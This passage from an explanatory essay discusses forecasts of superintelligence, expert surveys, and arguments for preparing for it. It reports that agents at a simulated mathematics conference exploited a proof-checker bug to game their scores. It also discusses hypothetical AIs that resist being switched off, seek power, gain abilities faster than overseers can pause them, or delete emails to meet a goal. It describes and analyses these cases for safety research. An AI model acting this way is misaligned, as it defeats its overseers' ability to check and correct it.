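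### Data, concepts and reliable scores

AI companies may run out of good text to train on before the end of the decade. Models can write more text, but a model that learns uncritically from its own output tends to get worse. A more promising method is to give a model extra time on a problem, keep its best answers and train its successor on them. This is easiest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, so it may help much less with negotiation or management. Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage of data to slow progress but probably not to stop it.

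Hardware also has limits. As models get larger, chips spend more time idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, so doubling the number of chips does not double the useful work. The supply of electricity, raw materials and sites for data centres also has to grow. AI might earn enough to pay for this expansion, or reduce the need for it by finding more efficient methods, but neither is certain.

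Another possible obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", is specific to machines that learn from human writing. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind report's authors, suggests that such machines may be limited to recombining concepts that people have already formed. The report gives the example of a modern model trained entirely on data from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

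AI's mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether this barrier exists. People had invented the technique that impressed Roman Sauer in OpenAI's proofs, as Lerchner's hypothesis would predict. But most human mathematicians also spend most of their time applying existing techniques. Even if a machine did form new concepts, it would have to test those about the physical world by slow experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that the barrier might keep individual AIs near the human level without stopping large groups of them from going beyond it.

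An AI that improves AI also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents began to use the same trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually organised a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. In a self-improving system, a bug like this could raise the scores of every new generation without making any of them more intelligent.

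That problem is likely to get worse as AI improves. People can judge much of today's AI by comparing it with experts, but they won't be able to do this for a system that surpasses every expert. AIs could help write and mark harder tests, but someone would have to check the AIs. Genewein and colleagues think a general test of superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem that could seriously slow progress.

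Finally, people may decide to slow down AI research even if faster progress is technically possible. A serious accident or a public backlash could lead governments to restrict it, but companies and armies that fear falling behind have strong reasons to continue. Predicting these decisions requires judgments about politics, so a researcher who is right about every technical question could still get the date wrong.

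### Whether adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring sudden change, because inventions take time to put to use. Companies have to turn a general method into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs arranged around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace at which people adapt to limit the spread of AI in the same way, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

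People who expect rapid progress can reply that this argument is about AI's effects on the economy. A superintelligence could exist in one company's data centre while most hospitals still use software from 2020. AI companies also face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than most companies, since they can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it.

Anthropic's experience gives each side some support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. As staff adopted new AI tools, they produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and staff were spending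 time building tools to keep track of the agents. If a company with every reason to remove such obstacles still faces them, a hospital or a law firm will probably take much longer to overcome them.

Slow adoption can also delay the capability itself. A self-driving car learns about unusual roads by driving on them, and a system meant to manage a factory may need years of experience in real factories. The argument from adoption is therefore strongest against superintelligence in the strict sense arriving soon, since it would need such experience in nearly every domain. The argument is weaker against an AI that only has to be superhuman at AI research, because the company building it can provide the experience.

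### What the surveys found

Surveys show how much people disagree, though they have asked different groups different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran a survey for a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements. The most recent results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares Anthropic's staff with the American public.

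| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When is there an even chance that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Others in the same sample | When is there an even chance that machines can fully take over every *occupation*? | 2116 (median) |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 people, mainly AI researchers | Will scaling up current AI approaches lead to AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
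| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Can existing machine-learning methods produce AGI? | 27% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records | If most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) |
| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% of adults and 91% of staff said yes |

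The two AI Impacts results are 69 years apart, and a year earlier they were 104 years apart (2060 and 2164), yet the questions describe almost the same event. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Respondents may picture a nurse's or plumber's whole job when they read "occupation", and something small and well defined when they read "task". Whatever the explanation, many respondents could not have had a settled forecast that both questions measured.

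The AAAI question was about scaling up current approaches and did not ask about dates, so the result does not necessarily contradict the optimists, though Landymore's *Tip the Scales* presents it as a rebuff to the technology industry. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the researchers found that current systems were weak at long-term planning, could not keep learning and lacked a structured memory of past events. Genewein and colleagues also believe that scaling up the basic method will not be enough, even for AGI. They differ from the sceptics mainly in thinking researchers may be able to add the missing parts fairly smoothly.

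In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. Together, the two answers give roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. Questions of this type are easy to misreport, and the institute revised an earlier report on the same panel after critics found an error in how it had presented one.

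The same panel underestimated near-term progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. One benchmark cannot show that the panel's date for AGI is also too late, but it is a reason to treat that date with caution.

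Forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals, so its trends can't be caused by changes in who responded. In 2025, only one of the forecasters it tracks, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date for AGI. Between January and April 2026, every tracked forecaster who revised a forecast chose an earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also raised its average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Such reversals suggest that forecasts respond strongly to the latest models, and many of the most striking results of 2026 came after these surveys.

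Anthropic's staff are unusually well informed, since they use the company's newest models every day. They also have a financial interest in its success, and many presumably joined because they expected AI to matter a great deal. Their disagreement with the public is still informative because the two groups mostly agree about what AI can do now. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, employed Americans expect AI to do an average of 28 per cent of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expect 75 per cent. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and by about the same amount. The two groups appear to reason about the economy in similar ways but start from very different predictions about AI.

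Their experience with AI differs too. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent say that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. That could explain much of the gap, although the staff's work, such as programming, also suits AI unusually well. A Nobel-level discovery would also not require a superintelligence, since AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize for a system that only predicts protein structures.

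### Two pictures of AI

Field found that experts tended to hold one of two views of future AI. Some saw it as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could always turn off. Others saw it as an agent that would try to preserve itself and might be uncontrollable. Those who saw it as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner, worried less about catastrophe and knew less of the vocabulary of AI safety research. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

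Field suggests some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Causation could equally run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to study its dangers. He also asked participants to read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much, which is some evidence against the idea that a little more information would produce agreement.

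Field's sample was small and not very representative. About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and at most about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported his study. The survey is therefore better evidence that the two views exist than of how common each is.

Experts extrapolate differently partly because they start from different places. Field cites a distinction by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which starts from the limit of very advanced ones. An engineer who has spent years repairing models that fail on unfamiliar data will notice how much still has to be fixed. Someone who starts from the limit asks whether anything would stop progress, and finds few definite barriers. One of Field's respondents objected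 that extrapolating Moore's law far enough would predict transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help predict how soon the trend will stop.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Researchers disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute required an AI that could outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A system that made brilliant discoveries but could not run a school office might meet the first definition but would fail the second. The Institute's post is also inconsistent, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating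 the top human performance, which the grid by Morris and colleagues classes as Superhuman rather than Expert. None of these surveys asked about superintelligence in the strict sense, so their AGI forecasts give, at best, the earliest date it might arrive.

Researchers disagree about facts as well as about what "superintelligence" means, so a shared definition would not end the dispute. One way to test whether a disagreement is only about words is to ask for predictions that don't use the disputed word. Sacher and colleagues asked people how much of their own work AI would do by 2030, and the answers were still far apart. Researchers also disagree about how quickly the cost of research will rise, whether machines can form new concepts, and how long a round of self-improvement will take.

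Better measurements would settle some of these disagreements, but people can also agree on a measurement and disagree about what it implies. METR (2025) reported that some people expected automating AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic. To find out where their views differed, METR ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate after each of several hypothetical results.

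## Why reason about something that may never exist?

Researchers may never agree whether superintelligence will arrive in ten years, in a hundred or not at all. People who study it or want governments to prepare for it therefore need a reason that does not depend on winning that dispute.

Scientists have sometimes had good reason to study an event that never happened. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, American physicists worried that the heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski tells this story in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk against worrying about superintelligence, and he considers their concern legitimate. The physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. The atmosphere did not catch fire, but the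 calculation was still worth doing, because otherwise they would have run the test without knowing the risk.

There are at least five arguments for reasoning about superintelligence before anyone has built it. Some hold only if there is a real chance that someone will build it, while others would hold even if it were impossible.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose a government has to decide whether to pay for research on controlling a superintelligence. In the simplest model, it should pay if:

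p × r × L > C

- p is the probability that someone builds a superintelligence.
- r is the reduction in risk, meaning how far the research lowers the chance of a disaster if someone does build one.
- L is the loss that a disaster would cause.
- C is the cost of the research.

The two sides are equal when p is C ÷ (r × L), which is the break-even probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the research costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The break-even probability is then $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $100 trillion), or 1 per cent, so the research is worth its cost if superintelligence is more likely than that.

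The table keeps the loss at $100 trillion and varies the other figures, which are also invented.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking how far AI has automated AI research | $10 million | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Research programme | $10 billion | 1 | 1% |
| Same programme, less effective | $10 billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| Same programme, almost useless | $10 billion | 0.01 | 100% |
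| Halting most AI development for some years | $2 trillion | 5 | 40% |

Genewein and colleagues recommend the measure in the top row, which they describe as modest but possibly of disproportionate benefit. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent should both support that measure, as well as the research programme if it is effective. They would still disagree about the halt.

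The argument does depend on feasibility, because if superintelligence is impossible, p is zero and even the cheapest measure is a waste of money. The surveys contain no estimate of p for superintelligence in the strict sense, but experts who give AGI a fair chance by 2050 would probably not put p below 1 per cent.

The value of r matters as much as p, as the three versions of the research programme show, though people argue mostly about p. Ceglowski doubts that anyone could make a self-improving machine safe when people "can't even build a secure webcam". If he is right, r is close to zero, and the research is not worth funding even if superintelligence is certain to arrive. r could even be negative, because research that makes powerful AI easier to control might also encourage companies to build it sooner.

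The government could also spend the money on something else. If preventing malaria brings $5 of benefit for every dollar spent, the research has to do at least as well, so its break-even probability rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Pascal replies that the stranger is almost certainly lying, so the stranger raises the offer until the fortune, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal decides only by this calculation, he has to hand his wallet to anyone who names a large enough number.

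Ceglowski sees the same trick in arguments about AI, which he says rely on "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities". His example is Bostrom's description of how many lives a good future could contain. If one teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one life, Bostrom writes, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

If L is a billion times larger than in the example above, the break-even probability of the research programme falls from 1 per cent to one in 100 billion. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero. Nobody can rule out an equally small chance that the research itself would cause the disaster, either, and by the same calculation that chance would be enough reason to reject the research.

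This objection defeats any case for preparation that works only when the loss is astronomical. But the original example had a loss of less than a year of the world's output and a break-even probability of 1 per cent. People routinely insure their houses against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year. A sceptic can ask for the calculation to be repeated with an ordinary loss, and should distrust the argument if the conclusion changes.

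### When preparation takes longer than the warning

Some people accept that superintelligence is possible but think it is too far away to matter now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum that the right time to start preparing depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the preparation will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act.

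Russell also compares humanity's position to an email exchange, which Henshall retells in a profile for *TIME*. An advanced alien civilisation writes, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. After more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, Russell said that humanity had "returned to the office". But he had also become more worried that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

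Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a survey of experts to argue against worrying about superintelligence. Most of them expected it to take more than 25 years, which he described as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention. It added that the same survey could have carried the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

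Whether people can safely wait to prepare depends on how much warning they get. Suppose that adequate preparation takes 20 years, because governments have to train researchers and negotiate treaties, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years. If work starts today, there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive before people are prepared. Each year of delay adds one percentage point to that chance. If people wait for an unmistakable sign that comes five years ahead, they will be unprepared whenever superintelligence arrives, but if the sign comes 20 years ahead, they can safely wait for it.

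Nobody knows how much warning there would be before superintelligence arrived. In an article for *Scientific American*, Russell recalls that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An expert's denial can go out of date overnight, but machines take longer to build, and the first reactor did not run until 1942. AI has sometimes moved faster than that in a single skill. The reported wins on Zero Energy came less than eight months after a model first succeeded on the AI Security Institute's small test network.

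The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, writes that he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that people are close to cloning dinosaurs. Waiting is the right policy for dinosaurs, because a fence takes months to build and a newly hatched Tyrannosaurus would take years to grow, but it would be the wrong policy if the fence took longer to build than the dinosaur took to grow. As evidence that superintelligence was not close, Newport also said that coding models struggled to produce more than basic demonstrations, but the translation of Bun has since made that evidence outdated.

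His comparison suggests a better objection, that nobody can design a paddock without knowing roughly what will be in it. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, but someone who tried in 1965 to prepare for Good's ultraintelligent machine could not have known how a language model would work, so much of that preparation would have been useless. The need for an early start therefore best supports preparations that take a long time and would help with many kinds of AI, such as training people to test it and setting up institutions where they can work.

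An early start makes sense even if superintelligence is a long way off, but not if it will never come. Russell compares it to an asteroid already on a collision course and to aliens who have announced their visit. These comparisons are good replies to people who say "not soon", but people who say "never" can reasonably answer that we have no such warning of superintelligence.

### What an impossible engine is good for

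Physicists learn a good deal from things they know cannot exist. One is the Carnot engine, an imaginary engine that turns heat into work with no friction and no avoidable waste. Its efficiency is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 kelvin and cooling water at 300 kelvin, it turns half the heat into work.

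Nobody will ever build a Carnot engine, and it would be useless because it would have to run infinitely slowly. But no real engine can be more efficient between the same two temperatures. If this limit is below 60 per cent for the available steam and cooling water, an engineer can reject an inventor's promise of 60 per cent without looking at the drawings. The engineer can also use the formula for the limit to see that hotter steam would raise it.

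Superintelligence can serve as a limiting case in the same way. *The Power of Intelligence* uses the word for a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must obey the laws of physics, and notes that any limit on such a mind also applies to everything less intelligent. For example, light takes more than 18 milliseconds to travel from New York to London, so even a superintelligence in London could not respond to a change in a New York share price sooner than that. The same limit applies to today's trading programs.

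Genewein and colleagues explain why such a ceiling is useful for thinking about the future of AI. Researchers can extrapolate from present systems, but actual superintelligence may turn out very different. They can also set an upper bound on it with the theory of AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run. Using the concept this way does not require superintelligence to be feasible, just as using the Carnot formula does not require anyone to build the engine.

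Other idealisations are less dependable because they are approximations, not ceilings. Without friction, any object on a 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. That is nearly right for a block of ice with a friction coefficient of 0.02, which accelerates at about 4.7, but badly wrong for a block of rubber with a coefficient of 0.8, which does not move.

Any limit on what a superintelligence could do also applies to every weaker system, just as the Carnot formula applies to every real heat engine. Predictions of what a superintelligence would do are idealisations, like the frictionless plane, and may not hold for weaker systems. Suppose that a perfect planner with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. A mediocre planner might never think of resisting, or might try it only in rare circumstances. A physicist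 can measure the friction on a sliding block and calculate the error in the idealisation. Nobody has a similar measurement for AI, and nobody has shown that AI systems in general behave more like ideal agents as they become more capable.

An idealisation can also leave out what someone wants to know. Standard AIXI is not part of the world it acts on, so it cannot represent itself as a machine that people could unplug, which makes it unsuitable for questions about off switches. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

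Even theoretical upper limits are often too high to be much help. Proofs about the difficulty of a mathematical problem usually concern its worst cases, and a computer may still find good answers to typical ones. Delivery companies, for example, plan routes every morning even though finding the best route can be impossibly slow. Genewein and colleagues admit that modern AI owes little to the theory of AIXI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which engineers cannot immediately use to build a modern combustion engine.

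### Testing a design with unlimited power

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes that designers imagine their AI suddenly knowing every fact and being able to bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then cause a catastrophe, or if they cannot be confident that it wouldn't, they should treat this as a bug in the design, even though the AI will never have such power.

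Suppose a company builds an assistant whose goal is to keep the number of unanswered emails as low as possible. If it can only draft replies, it will pursue the goal that way. With unlimited power, it might delete every message or stop people from writing to the company at all. Nobody expects an email assistant to go that far, but imagining it shows that the goal is wrong. It also suggests that if the company lets the assistant delete spam next month, it might delete legitimate emails too.

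Yudkowsky uses a rocket as an analogy. If NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's software and make its engines explode, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program had a serious fault, even if no such alignment was due for a century. The fault could probably show up in other ways too.

He applies the test to a plan in which programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. The plan fails if the AI gains power faster than the programmers can respond. If they check once a day, an AI whose abilities double every month will be only about 2 per cent more capable at each check, but one whose abilities double every hour will be nearly 17 million times more capable. Yudkowsky argues that the design should not depend on ruling out the second rate, even though most people would think it absurd. He would prefer an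 AI that notices any new ability of its own and pauses until a programmer approves it.

For the same reason, he prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. When an AI gains new options, a list of forbidden actions will probably miss some dangerous ones, but a cautious list of permitted actions will exclude any new option until someone adds it.

The test doesn't assume feasibility, since everyone agrees that omnipotence is impossible. Software testers do something similar when they type 10,000 letters into a surname field. An IEEE Spectrum article makes a related point in reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the risks of AI. When a safety culture works, according to the article, it is because people point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them.

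Yudkowsky requires an AI with unlimited power to fail safely, even if it can't use that power well. People expect the same of a fuse, which can't carry every current but should blow before the wires catch fire. One could object that no other engineer has to meet this standard, since a bridge only has to hold more than it will ever carry. But unlike a bridge, an AI with a badly chosen goal may search for ways around the measures that restrain it. Yudkowsky counts the search itself as a fault, even if the AI is sure to find nothing.

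The objection that nobody can carry out the test is harder to answer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 as if programmers chose what their program would try to do. Companies now train large networks on vast amounts of data, and nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it would do with powers it has never had. Researchers can give a model more freedom in a simulation and watch it, but only up to a point. In practice, the omnipotence test is more a way of finding unstated assumptions than a test with a result. One such assumption, that no agent would find a bug in the proof checker, turned out to be false at the simulated mathematics conference.

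An AI that passed the test could also still be unsafe at lower levels of ability. A clumsy surgeon who wants the patient to live might kill the patient by mistake, while an all-powerful surgeon with the same intention would not. Ordinary testing is therefore still needed to catch incompetence.

Yudkowsky accepts that designers should also restrict what an AI can do, as a second line of defence. For example, they might put its computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to seek outside contact seeks it anyway. He wants them to build each line of defence as if the other will fail. As long as nobody can verify what a trained model would do with more power, designers will have to rely heavily on such restrictions.

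### Thought experiments as a check on trends

People usually predict future AI by looking at present AI and extending the trends. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, argues that this is a good start but misses abilities that appear unexpectedly as systems grow. He recommends checking such predictions against other "anchors", his word for things that future AI may resemble.

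One anchor for reasoning about future AI is people. In January 2022 Steinhardt listed some things that people did well and AI did badly, including using tools such as search engines, learning efficiently from a textbook and planning over months. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to learn to do them well, and AI agents now routinely use search engines. The danger of this anchor is that it encourages people to imagine an AI as a person.

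Steinhardt's third anchor is a thought experiment in which the AI is a perfect optimiser, which always takes the action that best achieves its objective. Suppose the objective is to predict how people would continue a piece of text. If people usually follow a question about a popular myth by repeating the myth, a perfect optimiser will repeat it too, even if it could work out the truth. Someone who only extended the trend in accuracy might instead expect larger models to become steadily more truthful. Steinhardt also uses this anchor to predict that sufficiently powerful systems will tend to seek power, since power is useful for many goals.

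This argument assumes only that future systems will be better optimisers than present ones, not that they will become superintelligent.

Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can learn from thought experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), few people object to using them to illustrate a complicated situation, but using them to investigate reality is controversial. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton tries to explain why physicists seem to have benefited from many thought experiments, even though scientists learn about nature by observing it and a thought experiment involves no observation. His answer is that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form, so its conclusion is only as good as its premises.

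On Norton's view, imagining a perfect optimiser supplies no new evidence about AI, but it can show people consequences of their beliefs that they may not have noticed. *How Thought Experiments Increase Understanding* defends a more generous view, that thought experiments can aim at understanding as well as knowledge. One way they do so is by controlling irrelevant factors, as a laboratory does. Assuming a perfect optimiser rules out incompetence as a cause of harm, so any remaining harm must come from the objective or the situation.

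Ceglowski objects that nobody can test reasoning about superintelligence. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and, with current technology, completely inaccessible to experiment. This is true of some claims. If someone says that an AI will begin to deceive people only once it is superintelligent, and will then do it too well for anyone to notice, no earlier observation could count against the claim. But other claims can be tested on current systems. For example, anyone can ask an ordinary language model about a popular myth and see whether it repeats the myth. Ceglowski's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer thought experiments that also predict something about weaker systems.

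Steinhardt also acknowledges that treating an AI as an ideal optimiser ignores most of what researchers know about real neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and that training changes them gradually. Early thought experiments also tended to involve a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. He concludes that thought experiments are useful for identifying broad problems but unreliable on the details, so solving the problems will take experiments on real systems. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), his follow-up a week later, works through one thought experiment in detail to show that the method often reveals future risks.

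### A level that may stay empty

The least ambitious use of the concept is as the top level of a scale. In *AI and Legal Argumentation*, Eliot (2020) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to grade computer systems for legal reasoning, from Level 0, where lawyers work on paper, to Level 6. A Level 4 system can reason without human help in a limited area of law, such as parking fines, and a Level 5 system can do so in every area. Both remain within the range of human intelligence.

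Level 6 is for superhuman legal reasoning. Eliot says nobody knows what that would consist of. He calls the level a "placeholder for that which might never occur" and takes no position on whether anyone will reach it.

The placeholder is modestly useful. Without it, readers might assume that legal reasoning can't get better than the best that humans can do, and Eliot needs the contrast to explain Level 5. But Eliot doesn't describe the top level in a way that would help researchers recognise it. Dmitri Mendeleev, by contrast, predicted the weights and densities of the elements missing from his nineteenth-century periodic table, so chemists could recognise gallium when they found it. The top level is immune to objections about feasibility mainly because Eliot claims so little about it.

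### "The idea that eats smart people"

Ceglowski subtitled his talk "The Idea That Eats Smart People", and he argues in part that clever arguments are a poor guide to strange conclusions. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will reach the Earth in two years, and whose case seems irrefutable after an hour. A listener who takes what he calls the inside view will judge the argument on its merits and join them. The outside view takes in the robes, the remote compound and the visitors' habit of speaking in unison, and leads to the conclusion that they are a cult.

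He borrows a related idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read several alternative histories of the world and found each convincing. He then read the rebuttals and found those convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that he could not put much trust in his feeling of being convinced.

This is good advice for anyone who has come to believe in superintelligence through abstract argument alone. It is also possible to estimate how much difference it should make. Ceglowski breaks the case for a runaway superintelligence into six premises:

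1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including much more intelligent ones.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at the speed of a computer.
6. It would want to improve itself, and could do so repeatedly.

If the six premises are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, there is a 53 per cent chance that all of them are. That falls to 12 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance, and to 1.6 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. A long argument can therefore seem persuasive at every step and still probably be wrong. But Ceglowski finds the first two premises easy to accept. If those are certain and the other four each have a 50 per cent chance, the result is about 6 per cent. That is far too low to justify the $2 trillion halt in the earlier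 example, but high enough to justify the $10 billion research programme if it reduces the risk by a percentage point. The outside view is therefore a reason to choose cheaper preparations, but rarely a reason to make none.

The outside view has also changed since 2016. Ceglowski could then say that AI had succeeded by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, with nothing resembling self-improvement, but AI now writes and tests code for AI companies. People who warn about superintelligence can still look like a cult from the outside, but some of their earlier predictions have come true, and a fair outside view has to include that too.

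Ceglowski has another objection that does not depend on probabilities. He quotes the remark that if everybody contemplates the infinite "instead of fixing the drains", many people will die of cholera. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to atomic scientists who cared only about whether the atmosphere would burn and forgot that they were building nuclear weapons. The comparison supports limiting the attention superintelligence gets, but not ignoring the question. The scientists who calculated in 1945 whether the atmosphere would burn were right to do so, and their work did not stop anyone else from thinking about the bomb.

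### What would be left if superintelligence were impossible

The table shows which uses of the concept would remain if someone proved that no machine can ever be superintelligent in the strict sense, and which would remain if superintelligence were possible but a century away.

| Use of the concept | If it is impossible | If it is a century away |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and risks | None | Supports cheap measures, if they would still help in a century |
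| Starting early | None | Supports work that takes longer than the likely warning |
| Limiting case | Its ceilings still apply to weaker systems | The same |
| Omnipotence test | Still exposes hidden assumptions | The same |
| Thought experiments | Useful where they predict something about weaker systems | The same, and some may also apply to superintelligence itself |
| Placeholder level | Marks a level that stays empty | Marks a level that nobody has reached |

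The concept would therefore keep some value even if the sceptics were completely right. The omnipotence test is its most defensible use, because it can improve the design of an email assistant without predicting anything about the future. Limiting cases are just as defensible when used as upper bounds, but much less so when used to predict behaviour.

Arguments that don't assume superintelligence is feasible justify much less than arguments that do. An engineer can cite the omnipotence test as a reason to rewrite an assistant's goal, and a researcher can cite a thought experiment as a reason to run an actual experiment. Neither is a reason to halt an industry or to spend billions on a danger that may never arise. Anyone who wants a government to take such measures has to defend estimates of how likely superintelligence is and how much the measures would help.

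## How does the concept organise thinking about catastrophic risk?

A government that halted AI development would mainly be trying to prevent a disaster in which a machine far more capable than people pursues a goal they do not share and they cannot stop it. The idea of a superintelligence raises the questions of whether such a machine's goals would match people's, what it would do to achieve them, and whether people could check its work well enough to notice problems in time. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats these as linked challenges and points out that solving the first two would still leave the third.

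These questions don't arise for a chess program, and many other dangers of AI are unrelated to them. Criminals can use a language model to write convincing fraudulent letters, and a company that automated most office work could become more powerful than any government. Aguirre, who opposes building superintelligence, also lists mass disruption, new weapons and war between rival powers. He says many of these risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted.

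### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise and kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

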